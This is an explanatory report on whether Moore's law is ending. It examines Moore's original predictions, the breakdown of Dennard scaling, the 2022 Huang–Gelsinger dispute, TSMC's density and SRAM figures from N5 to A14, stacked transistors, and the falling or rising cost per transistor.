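# Is Moore's Law Ending? Heterogeneous Integration, Specialised Chip Architectures and the Future Growth of Computing Power

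## What Moore's law claims and what is disputed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a chemist who co-founded the chipmaker Intel. It describes what the chip industry has achieved, not a law of physics, and for half a century the industry has also used it as a timetable. Engineers and executives now disagree about whether the doubling continues. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use the name for several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

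### Transistors, dies and process nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows between two of its terminals, the source and the drain, when the voltage on a third, the gate, rises above the threshold voltage. Some of the transistors on a processor form logic, the circuits that compute. Many of the others form SRAM, fast memory on the same piece of silicon.

Manufacturers make these circuits by a process similar to printing. *The End of Moore's Law*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes how a machine projects patterns of light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and the light sets off chemical reactions that add or remove material. One wafer carries many copies of a circuit. The manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies, each holding one copy, and seals each die in a package with connections to the outside. Small errors in alignment or timing ruin some copies, and the share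 that works is called the yield.

A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology. The industry named nodes after the memory chips of the day in the 1980s, and after the size of the features on the chip from the early 1990s, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. The numbers kept shrinking after they no longer matched any dimension on the chip, so a node's name doesn't show how small its transistors are. On a "5-nanometre" chip, the transistor gates repeat every 48 nanometres and the finest wires every 36, according to roadmap figures in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

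### Moore's two predictions

The original Moore's law is the claim that the number of components per chip at which each component costs least doubles every year. Moore (1965) made this claim in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, when he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. Components include transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors. If a chip has few components, each bears a large share of the cost of the silicon and the package. If it has too many, yield drops and the cost per component rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975.

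Moore based his forecast on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Brooks points out that the earliest was a single transistor, not a circuit. The forecast still came close. In 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, half the predicted number.

*Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) broke down the growth in chip complexity by cause. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in the complexity of the largest chips. Larger dies accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. The densest new memory designs had almost no wasted space left, so he estimated that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without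 further gains from cleverness, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel soon dropped the type of memory chip that had persuaded him, but microprocessors have kept roughly to the two-year pace since the early 1970s, as Mack notes in IEEE Spectrum.

Moore also changed the quantity he tracked. His 1975 curve follows the most complex chips of each year and leaves out the cost minimum. The Chip Letter maintains that the law concerns the number of components with the lowest unit cost, not the largest number possible. That reading fits the 1965 article well but the 1975 paper poorly, so what Moore meant does not settle which quantity to track.

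### Dennard scaling and its breakdown

Neither prediction concerned the speed of computers. A separate rule, Dennard scaling, linked smaller transistors to faster machines. Moore anticipated the basic idea in 1965, when he wrote that shrinking a circuit would let it run "at higher speed for the same power per unit area". In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Robert Dennard's group at IBM (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) divided every dimension of a transistor, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate, by a factor κ. They also divided the voltages by κ and multiplied by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the device stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one. The group built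 devices to test this for κ = 5, and the measured curves for the two sizes were very similar once the axes were adjusted for the factor of five.

The benefit shows up in the formula for dynamic power, the power a chip spends on switching:

power ∝ N × C × V² × f

Here N is the number of gates (in this sense, small logic circuits of a few transistors), C the capacitance that each must charge, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) works through one generation, for which κ has typically been 1.4. In the same area there is room for κ² times as many gates. Each has 1/κ of the capacitance, the square of the voltage falls to 1/κ², and the clock runs κ times faster. Multiplied together:

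κ² × (1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1

So a chip of the same size could hold twice as many gates, run them 1.4 times faster and give off no more heat. The cancellation depends on the voltage. The same sum with a voltage that no longer falls comes out quite differently:

| Change over one generation, κ = 1.4 | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
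| Gates per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance per gate | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Leakage stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor below its threshold voltage still passes a small current, which grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. How steeply it grows depends on temperature, not device size, so shrinking the transistor does not help. Dennard and colleagues had warned in 1974 that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", though they saw this as a concern mainly for memory circuits. By 2005 it was a problem for whole processors. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, estimates that lowering the threshold by about 160 millivolts increases leakage a hundredfold. If the threshold cannot fall,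 lowering the supply voltage saves energy but makes the transistor slower. The paper reports that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, from the 130-nanometre generation onward.

Clock frequency had been doubling each generation, well above the factor of 1.4 that scaling alone would give, because designers also divided the processor's work into shorter steps. As a result, power density rose thirtyfold, even though voltages were falling for much of that time. Once voltage stopped falling, there was no thermal margin left, and clock speeds stalled around 2005. The fastest desktop processors that year ran at just under 4 gigahertz. One that Intel announced in September 2022 reached 5.8 gigahertz, according to the company's live blog (Schultz, 2022). Clock speed therefore rose by about half in seventeen years, only slightly more than the factor of 1.4 that scaling alone would once have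 given in a single generation.

Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding ever more transistors would eventually melt the chip. This is true if they all switch at ever higher clock speeds. The breakdown of Dennard scaling did end the automatic gain in speed, but transistor counts kept rising after 2005. Manufacturers held clock speeds down and used the extra transistors for several processor cores working in parallel.

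### Four claims under one name

Since then, it has mattered which quantity a speaker means. The simplest is the number of transistors on a single chip, or die. A manufacturer can raise it by making the die larger as well as by making the transistors smaller, as Moore's factor of 20 shows. However, the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 800 square millimetres, which is known as the reticle limit.

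Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit area, does not depend on die size, so it reflects progress in manufacturing more closely than the number of transistors on a chip does. Density can improve while the count on most chips barely changes. Mack observed in 2015 that it had become economical to put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but that few designs used close to that many. Most products did not need more transistors, and benefited from smaller ones because they made chips cheaper.

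Cost per transistor depends on density and on the price of finished silicon. According to Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum, the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 per cent a year over the decade before 2015, while the price of a square centimetre of finished silicon rose by about 10 per cent a year. Together, these changes cut the cost of a transistor by about 17 per cent a year (0.75 × 1.10 ≈ 0.83). If the price of silicon had risen by a third each year, the same increase in density would not have reduced the cost.

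The fourth claim is about computing performance, which is often said to double every eighteen months. Moore disowned that figure and, in remarks that The Chip Letter reproduces, attributed it to Dave House, an Intel colleague, who had combined a two-year doubling of complexity with the increasing speed of the transistors. House's calculation depended on Dennard scaling, which has since broken down. This is therefore the one claim of the four that has lost its original basis, although performance has kept improving by other means.

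### Huang and Gelsinger in September 2022

Two chief executives gave opposite verdicts on Moore's law within about a week. One was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many similar calculations at once. Nvidia had just launched an expensive graphics card, the RTX 4090. Windows Central's *Nvidia CEO declares Moore's Law dead following high-priced RTX 4090 launch* quotes his reply to reporters' questions about prices: "Moore's law is dead." He said that chips no longer delivered "twice the performance at the same cost" every year and a half, and that a wafer had become "a ton more expensive". His claim is about performance and cost, on House's eighteen-month schedule, so transistor counts could still have been doubling.

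Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, told developers that Moore's law was "alive and well", but he was counting transistors per package, and a package can hold many dies. Schultz reports that he pointed to new packaging that lets designers "further increase the number of transistors per device", and The Next Platform (2022) quotes his target of going from about 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by the end of the decade. A slide he had shown in August at the chip-design conference Hot Chips (2022) also plots transistors per package. By this measure, the curve can keep rising because a company puts more silicon in the package, even if no transistor gets smaller or cheaper.

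Moore's 1965 article gives Gelsinger some support, since it said that it might prove cheaper "to build large systems out of smaller functions" in separate packages. The August slides include this passage, but Moore's curve counted the components on one chip. Even on Gelsinger's measure, the target is slower than the two-year pace, because a tenfold rise in eight years is a doubling every 2.4 years. Doubling every two years would give 1.6 trillion. TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* reports that he later accepted that the law had not kept its usual pace.

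Digital Trends' *Intel says Moore's Law is alive and well. Nvidia says it's dead* points out that each man's version suited his business. Nvidia buys its wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was raising prices, and Huang had to defend Nvidia's own prices. Intel was promising five nodes in four years and trying to win customers for its new business making other companies' chips. Huang was talking about what a buyer gets for the money, which is closer to Moore's 1965 argument than a count of transistors per package is. Digital Trends also takes him to have meant Rock's law, the rule that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, but his words do not really fit that.

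Gelsinger has since left Intel for the venture firm Playground Global. In More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, he said that inference (running trained AI models) has to become 10,000 times better. He looked to new computing architectures, some of which his firm finances, for much of that improvement.

### Gargini and Dally

Two engineers have made the opposing cases more carefully. Paolo Gargini spent 34 years at Intel, where he became director of technology strategy. He chaired the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors from 1998 and its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, from 2016, according to the IEEE Council on Superconductivity's *Paolo Gargini*. These roadmaps set out which technical advances the industry will need and when. Chip History's *Paolo Gargini* credits him with coaxing researchers from different companies into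 the alliances "needed to keep Moore's law alive". The work gave him a wide view of what laboratories were developing, but also a stake in the law continuing, since a roadmap is of little use once suppliers stop believing in the next generation. Gargini argues, mainly about transistors per chip, that the count will keep rising through building upwards and through heterogeneous integration, the joining of separately made components into one system. In 2020 he proposed replacing node names with three numbers (gate spacing, wire spacing and the number of stacked transistor layers) so that an added layer would count as progress. Stacking makes chips harder to cool, however. Moore dismissed the heat problem in 1965 because integrated circuits are flat and have a cooling surface close to every source of heat.

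Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, holds that manufacturing now contributes little and that progress has to come from accelerators, which are processors specialised for one class of computation. Nvidia designs processors and pays others to manufacture them, so it has an obvious interest in the view that design now matters more than manufacturing. Dally is also well placed to know how much a new node has improved an actual product. He is concerned with computing performance, above all the performance available from a given amount of energy, so Gargini could be right about the transistor count and Dally about performance. They disagree about how much an additional transistor is worth, now that power per unit area no longer stays constant automatically as transistors shrink.

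The evidence on that point includes measurements of transistor density and energy use, cost estimates, industry roadmaps and the record of products already on sale. It also includes analyses of where past gains came from, calculations of physical limits and forecasts of total compute.

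## Measured transistor density in manufactured chips

Transistor density, the most direct evidence of whether manufacturers are still making transistors smaller, is still rising. But TSMC's own figures imply that density for a typical mix of circuits now doubles about every nine or ten years instead of every two, and the memory cells on processors stayed almost the same size from 2020 to 2026.

### Three ways to measure density

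Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits arranged in rows. Cells in a row have the same height, which equals the spacing of the finest wires (the wiring pitch) multiplied by the number of wires that must fit across the cell. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. A manufacturer can therefore make logic denser by placing the wires or the gates closer together, or by redesigning the cell to need fewer wires.

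The "5-nanometre" chip has gates every 48 nanometres and wires every 36, so a cell six wires tall is 216 nanometres high. A two-input NAND gate has four transistors and is three gate pitches wide, or 144 nanometres. Its area is therefore about 0.031 square micrometres, which gives a density of 129 million transistors per square millimetre. Logic in real chips is less dense because designers leave room for wiring and use larger transistors where speed matters.

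For SRAM, manufacturers state the area of one memory cell, which holds one bit in six transistors. The cell on TSMC's N5 process measures 0.021 square micrometres, which gives about 286 million transistors per square millimetre. That is more than twice the density of the NAND gate, because the array repeats one small pattern and engineers have removed nearly all the empty space from it. The array also needs circuits around it to select and read the cells, so manufacturers also quote megabits per square millimetre for a whole memory block.

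The third measure is what TSMC calls chip density. It describes an imaginary chip that is 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Analogue circuits handle continuous signals, for example in the chip's links to the outside world, and they hardly shrink. If logic on a new node becomes 1.6 times as dense while SRAM and analogue circuits stay the same, and the shares refer to the area of the new chip, the gain is:

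0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 1.3

Between N5 and N3E, the second version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the headline gain in logic density was roughly 60 per cent, but the gain for the whole chip was roughly 30 per cent.

These are all the manufacturer's own figures, and most are ratios between one of its processes and the one before. They are useful for tracking one company over time but much less useful for comparing companies because, as eeNews Europe's *TSMC announces A14 chip manufacturing process* points out, some functions scale better in one company's process than in another's. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* cautions that the density in TSMC's numbers also depends heavily on which standard cell library a designer picks. These ratios don't give the density of an actual product, and for a node not yet in production they are only targets. But TSMC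 sells its processes partly on these numbers and has no reason to understate the gains, so if its own figures show slow progress, real progress is unlikely to be much faster.

### TSMC's nodes from N5 to A14

| Node | Volume production | Logic density | Chip density | SRAM cell (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2020 | starting point | starting point | 0.021 |
| N3, first version | late 2022 | 1.6–1.7 × N5 | – | 0.0199 |
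| N3E | late 2023 | 1.6–1.7 × N5 | 1.3 × N5 | 0.021 |
| N2 | late 2025 | about 1.2 × N3E (estimate) | 1.15 × N3E | 0.021 |
| A16 | late 2026 or 2027 | – | 1.07–1.10 × N2P | – |
| A14 | 2028 (planned) | 1.23 × N2 | 1.2 × N2 | under 0.017 |

The N3 cell sizes and logic gains come from WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). It describes the gains as "chip-level", but they must refer to logic, since Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives a chip-density gain of only 1.3 for N3E. That article labels the comparison as N3E against N3, but the baseline must be N5, because N3E is slightly less dense than the first N3.

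TSMC's *Logic*, a page of research abstracts, reports that N2 increases chip density by a factor of more than 1.15. The table's estimate for logic comes from reversing the calculation above, with SRAM blocks 1.1 times as dense and little change in analogue circuits. Volume production had started by the end of 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*.

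A16 is a variant of N2P (a faster version of N2) with the power wiring moved to the back of the chip. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), the organisers' summary of the June conference in Honolulu, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the start of mass production. TSMC's deputy chief operating officer, Kevin Zhang, told Tom's Hardware in April that the process would be ready in 2026 but that he expected volume production in 2027, because the timing depends on customers.

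TSMC (2025) announced that A14, its next full process step, would have more than 20 per cent higher logic density than N2 and enter production in 2028. According to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, the company released version 0.9 of the design kit in late November 2026, a sign that the process is broadly ready for customers to design chips.

Intel's comparable process is 18A. Its densest memory cell is 0.021 square micrometres, down from 0.024 on Intel 4 and the same size as TSMC's on N5 in 2020. TechPowerUp's *Intel 18A Node SRAM Density On-Par with TSMC* (2025) reports that a larger and faster cell shrank more, from 0.03 on Intel 3 to 0.023. Samsung started volume production of its first 2-nanometre process, SF2, in 2025 and of an improved version, SF2P, in 2026. 권 (2026) reports in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁* that Samsung plans a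 third version for 2027 or 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre process for 2029. These "2-nanometre" processes don't necessarily match N2 in density, and the latest gains Samsung has announced are in speed and power.

### How long density now takes to double

If density grows by some factor over some interval, and keeps growing at the same rate, then:

doubling time = interval × ln 2 ÷ ln(gain)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. About two years passed between N3E and N2, and chip density rose by a factor of 1.15. That gives a doubling time of 2 × 0.693 ÷ 0.140, or about 9.9 years. The table applies the same formula to the other steps, dating N5 to mid-2020 and A14 to mid-2028.

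| Step | Years | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E, logic | 3.5 | 1.6 | 5 years |
| N5 to N3E, chip density | 3.5 | 1.3 | 9 years |
| N3E to N2, chip density | 2 | 1.15 | 10 years |
| N2 to A14, logic | 2.5 | 1.23 | 8 years |
| N2 to A14, chip density | 2.5 | 1.2 | 10 years |
| N5 to A14, logic | 8 | about 2.4 | 6 to 7 years |
| N5 to A14, chip density | 8 | 1.8 | 9 to 10 years |
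| N5 to A14, SRAM cell | 8 | 1.24 | 26 years |

These results are sensitive to dates. If A14 arrives at the end of 2028 instead of the middle, the doubling time for chip density from N2 rises from just under ten years to more than eleven. No plausible change of dates brings it close to two years. Between 2020 and 2028, doubling every two years would have multiplied density by 16, and the slower pace that Mack reported for the decade before 2015 would have multiplied it by ten.

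The doubling time for chip density has stayed at nine or ten years throughout this period, but the reasons have changed. At N3, logic density improved a good deal and SRAM density hardly at all. At A14, the logic gain is much smaller, but SRAM cells are shrinking again, which offsets the difference. Logic scaling has therefore slowed too, though many accounts treat the slowdown as only a memory problem. The doubling time for logic alone rose from about five years at the start of the period to about eight at the end.

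Longer gaps between nodes have also slowed density growth. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports that manufacturers once developed a new process every 18 to 24 months and now take 24 to 36. New process names still appear every year because TSMC now releases small refinements between full nodes, so counting names would not reveal the slowdown. TSMC (2026) announced A13, which takes up 6 per cent less area than A14 and enters production a year later, and N2U, which improves logic density over N2P by 2 to 3 per cent.

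Power consumption has improved faster than density. According to figures compiled by Tom's Hardware, N3E uses 34 per cent less power than N5 at the same speed, and N2 uses 25 to 30 per cent less than N3E. TSMC expects A14 to cut power by a further 25 to 30 per cent. Together, these reductions would leave about a third of the original power after eight years, so power for the same work would halve every five to six years.

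For Gargini, the density figures mean that transistor counts on a flat die cannot keep growing at their old pace. A chip already at the reticle limit in N5 could hold only about 1.8 times as many transistors in A14, so further growth has to come from stacking or from putting more dies in a package. Dally's claim that manufacturing now contributes little looks right for density but somewhat too strong for power, which matters more to his argument.

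### Why memory shrinks less than logic

An SRAM cell stores its bit in a loop of four transistors. Two pull a point in the circuit up to the supply voltage, and two pull a point down to ground. Two more transistors, the pass gates, connect the loop to a pair of wires called bitlines. During a read, the pull-down transistors must be stronger than the pass gates, or the read could flip the stored bit. During a write, the pass gates must be strong enough to force the loop into its new state. A weaker pass gate makes reading safer but writing harder, so the designer must balance the two.

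TSMC used finFETs up to N3. In these transistors, current flows through thin upright fins, and the gate covers three sides of each fin. Designers can adjust a finFET's strength only in whole steps, by changing the number of fins. Over several generations, logic designers made their cells shorter by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already used only one, so this method could not shrink them further. Moore had described a similar limit for memory chips in 1975. Random differences between very small transistors also make SRAM harder to shrink, because a memory block is useful only if nearly all of its millions of cells remain stable at low voltage.

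WikiChip Fuse calculated the area of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM. On TSMC's 16-nanometre process, the chip would cover 255 square millimetres, with SRAM taking up 17.6 per cent. On N5, it would cover 56 square millimetres and SRAM's share would rise to 22.5 per cent. On N3, it would still cover 44 square millimetres because the SRAM would occupy the same 12.58 square millimetres as on N5, nearly 30 per cent of the die. The N3 estimate used provisional values that imply a increase in logic density of just under 1.4 times. With an increase of 1.6 times, the chip would cover about 40 square millimetres, nearly a third of it SRAM. As SRAM's share grows, further improvements in logic density reduce the chip's total area less. WikiChip Fuse expected AI hardware start-ups whose designs devote much of the die to SRAM to be worst affected.

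Nanosheet transistors relax the restriction on widths because designers can choose whatever sheet width they need. In these transistors, also called gate-all-around transistors, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, each completely surrounded by the gate. This improves control of the channel and reduces leakage. In 18A, Intel varied the width along a single sheet to give the pass gate and the adjacent pull-down transistor different strengths, as its engineers explained in a paper that LaPedus describes. Samsung was first to ship nanosheet chips, at 3 nanometres in 2022, but struggled with yield. TSMC adopted nanosheets with N2.

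### Whether the memory cell shrank at N2

Reports conflict on how much the SRAM cell shrank at N2. Tom's Hardware, citing a paper that TSMC was about to present, wrote in 2024 that the new transistors had cut the cell from 0.021 to about 0.0175 square micrometres. But a blog post, gu-log's *TSMC Went Two Full Nodes — and SRAM Barely Moved?*, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found almost no shrinkage over two nodes, based on data from the chip designer MediaTek.

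The abstract of TSMC's 2024 paper gives only the density of a memory block, about 38 megabits per square millimetre. The abstract of a February 2025 TSMC paper, on the company's research page *Memory*, gives both a block density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre and a cell size of 0.021 square micrometres. The cell is the same size as on N5, but the block is 1.1 times as dense as on the previous node.

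The figure of 0.0175 square micrometres was probably calculated from N2's higher density. WikiChip Fuse had estimated 31.8 megabits per square millimetre for N3E with a cell of 0.021, and scaling that cell to N2's density of 38 gives 0.021 × 31.8 ÷ 38, or about 0.0176. This calculation assumes that block density depends only on cell size. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* made the reverse mistake with the same assumption, concluding from Intel's cell size of 0.021 that 18A reached only about 31.8 megabits. After TSMC and Intel had both presented their results, IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reported 38.1 megabits for each, with the same cell size.

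TSMC gained the extra density by reducing the space taken up by the circuits around the memory cells. All the cells in a column share a bitline, and each one leaks a little current even when idle. If the column is too long, the combined leakage masks the signal from the cell being read. With FinFETs, a column could hold at most 256 cells. Nanosheet transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so TSMC could double the limit to 512 and use fewer sets of read and write circuits for the same amount of memory. It then linked two banks of 512 rows so that they work almost like one bank of 1,024. A longer bitline has more resistance and capacitance, which makes the far cells harder to write, so TSMC placed some of the supporting circuits at the far end.

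This kind of gain is limited. Without any supporting circuits, cells of 0.021 square micrometres would hold about 48 megabits per square millimetre, so those circuits now take up roughly a fifth of the block. Removing them entirely, which is impossible, would raise density by only another quarter. According to the VLSI Symposium summary, a different TSMC memory design on the 2-nanometre process, built to save energy, reached 37.4 megabits per square millimetre in silicon, so density has stayed about the same since.

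TSMC's A14 process brings a real reduction in the size of the SRAM cell. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) passed on a report that TSMC would shrink the cell by more than 19 per cent, to less than 0.017 square micrometres. In early November, Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* still treated this as an unconfirmed target and named the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes as the source of the latest reports on A14. The abstract of a paper that TSMC is due to present on 14 December at the International Electron Devices Meeting in San Francisco has since confirmed the target. According to IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), the abstract gives the same cell size, describes the cell as the smallest in the world, and says that yield is on track for production in 2028.

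TSMC's earlier figures also support this. The gain in chip density it gave for A14, a factor of 1.2, is almost as large as the gain in logic density, a factor of 1.23. SRAM makes up 30 per cent of the hypothetical chip, so the two gains can be this close only if memory density improves by about as much as logic density.

A 19 per cent cut in area allows about 24 per cent more cells in the same space. That is respectable for a single node, but it comes eight years after N5, and at that rate memory cell density doubles about every 26 years. WikiChip Fuse predicted in 2022 that cells would shrink again but not at the historical rate, which has been correct so far.

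### Backside power and stacked transistors

Nanosheets improved the transistor but kept the basic layout, with all the transistors in one layer and all the wiring above them. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring beneath the transistors. This leaves more room for the signal wires, which share space with the power wires on a conventional chip, and gives the current a shorter path with less resistance.

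Intel introduced backside power delivery in 18A under the name PowerVia. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* explains that A16 will be TSMC's first process to have it, in a more complicated form that connects the power wiring directly to each transistor's source and drain. TSMC promises that A16 will offer 7 to 10 per cent more density than N2P, and either 8 to 10 per cent more speed at the same power or 15 to 20 per cent less power at the same speed.

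Backside power increases density modestly, mainly in logic. Intel's engineers found that putting the vertical power connections inside an SRAM cell makes it considerably larger. Backside power also costs more and requires designers to rework the whole chip's power network. TSMC therefore reserves it for AI and other high-performance processors. A14 and A13, which TSMC aims at phones and personal computers, will keep their power wiring on the front. A12, planned for 2029, will combine the A14 generation of transistors with backside power.

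Logic circuits pair each n-type transistor, which conducts when the voltage on its gate is high, with a complementary p-type transistor, which conducts when the voltage is low. Today the two sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks one on top of the other, so that a pair needs roughly the area of one transistor. This could at most double logic density once, and the gain would be smaller in practice because the connections between the layers take up room.

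Laboratories have made steady progress on CFETs. TSMC showed its first in 2023, with gates 48 nanometres apart (Gianfagna, 2025, *TSMC Describes Technology Innovation Beyond A14*). At the Honolulu conference, Intel presented working inverters, the simplest logic circuit, with gates 45 nanometres apart and backside power. Samsung reached 42 nanometres with three sheets in each transistor. These spacings are no wider than on the "5-nanometre" chip described above, so manufacturers would not have to give up horizontal density to add a second layer.

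Heat during manufacture is one of the remaining obstacles. If a manufacturer finishes the lower transistor before building the upper one, the lower one has to survive the high temperatures of the later steps. IBM reported p-type transistors that remain stable above 900 degrees Celsius, which would make this sequence possible.

None of these companies has given a production date for CFETs. All the processes on TSMC's roadmap to 2029 use a single layer of nanosheets, so TSMC is unlikely to sell stacked transistors before 2030. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) concludes from the previous year's research papers that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl". Gargini's three-number replacement for node names is meant to capture advances like CFETs. The first product with stacked transistors would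 raise the layer count from one to two. Until then, only the other two numbers, the gate and wire spacings, change, by a few per cent a year.

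## What a transistor costs to make

Moore's 1965 prediction was about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, so transistor cost is its most direct test. For decades that cost fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. On TSMC's N3 process it fell by about 4 per cent a year at best, and on N2 it may have risen.

### How the cost used to fall

The cost of a transistor depends on three quantities:

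cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (working dies per wafer × transistors per die)

Yield matters because only working dies count. If it drops from 90 to 80 per cent, each usable transistor costs an eighth more. When two nodes have the same yield, the comparison is simpler:

new cost ÷ old cost = growth in wafer price ÷ growth in density

The economist Kenneth Flamm (2021) used an equivalent formula in *Measuring Moore's Law* to explain how fast transistor costs had fallen historically. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved the area of a transistor, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon hardly changed. The cost of a transistor therefore halved about every three years, a fall of 21 per cent a year. When nodes began to arrive every two years, the annual fall increased to almost 30 per cent.

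Processing costs stayed level only because manufacturers moved to larger wafers from time to time, which made each square centimetre cheaper to process. They last did so around 2002, when they adopted 300-millimetre wafers. Intel expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at its 22-nanometre node, but launched that node in 2012 without them. Without larger wafers, the cost of processing a square millimetre rose by a factor of 2.5 between 2002 and 2014, according to figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015. The area of a transistor shrank to about a twenty-fifth, so the cost per transistor still fell to about a ninth, or by 17 per cent a year. That matches the rate Mack gave for the decade before 2015. Flamm found it puzzling that the area per transistor in Intel's figures shrank by the same 38 per cent at each of five nodes, which suggests that Intel fitted a trend instead of measuring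 its chips.

### N3: a small saving for logic, none for a typical chip

Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, compared N3E with N5 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put the wafer price about 35 per cent higher. With the densest type of standard cell, a small processor core became 56 per cent denser. That gives:

1.35 ÷ 1.56 = 0.865

So the cost per transistor fell by nearly 14 per cent. Patel and Ahmad round this to 15 per cent and call it the weakest improvement from any major process in more than fifty years. The fall averages about 4 per cent a year over the three and a half years between the two nodes.

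Few products contain only logic circuits. For TSMC's hypothetical mixed chip, density rose by only 30 per cent, so the cost per transistor rose by about 4 per cent (1.35 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.04). Patel and Ahmad describe this as effectively flat. They expected designers to avoid higher costs by changing their designs, for example by moving only the computing circuits to N3 and leaving SRAM and analogue circuits on older, cheaper dies.

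The 35 per cent figure came from industry rumour, but TSMC's spending plans in Arizona support it. The first phase, for N5, was to cost $12–13 billion and produce 20,000 wafers a month. The second raised the total to $40 billion and added 30,000 N3 wafers a month. Capacity for one wafer a month therefore costs $600,000–650,000 for N5 and $900,000–930,000 for N3, an increase of 38 to 55 per cent.

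### N2: about $30,000 a wafer, compared with what?

TSMC does not publish wafer prices, so every figure for N2 is an estimate or a leak. Most reports put an N2 wafer at about $30,000. They disagree much more about the price of an N3 wafer, so the estimated change in cost per transistor from N3 to N2 depends on which N3 price is used.

TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) took the $30,000 figure from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Sims's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* cited the same newspaper and put the increase over N3 at 66 per cent, which implies about $18,000 for an N3 wafer. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cited two later reports. EE Times put N3 at around $20,000 and N2 at least 50 per cent higher, while Investor.com's supply-chain sources put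 N3 at $25,000–27,000.

| N2 wafer price relative to N3 | Cost per transistor, typical chip (density × 1.15) | Cost per transistor, logic only (density × 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 4% lower | 8% lower |
| 20% higher | 4% higher | unchanged |
| 50% higher | 30% higher | 25% higher |
| 66% higher | 44% higher | 38% higher |

Scotten Jones of TechInsights, a firm that models chip costs, is sceptical of the $30,000 figure. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, worked back from TSMC's accounts and concluded that N3 wafers sold in volume for thousands of dollars less than $20,000. He also expected most N2 customers to pay less than $30,000, because TSMC charges much less per wafer on large orders. The reports may therefore disagree partly because they give prices paid by different customers.

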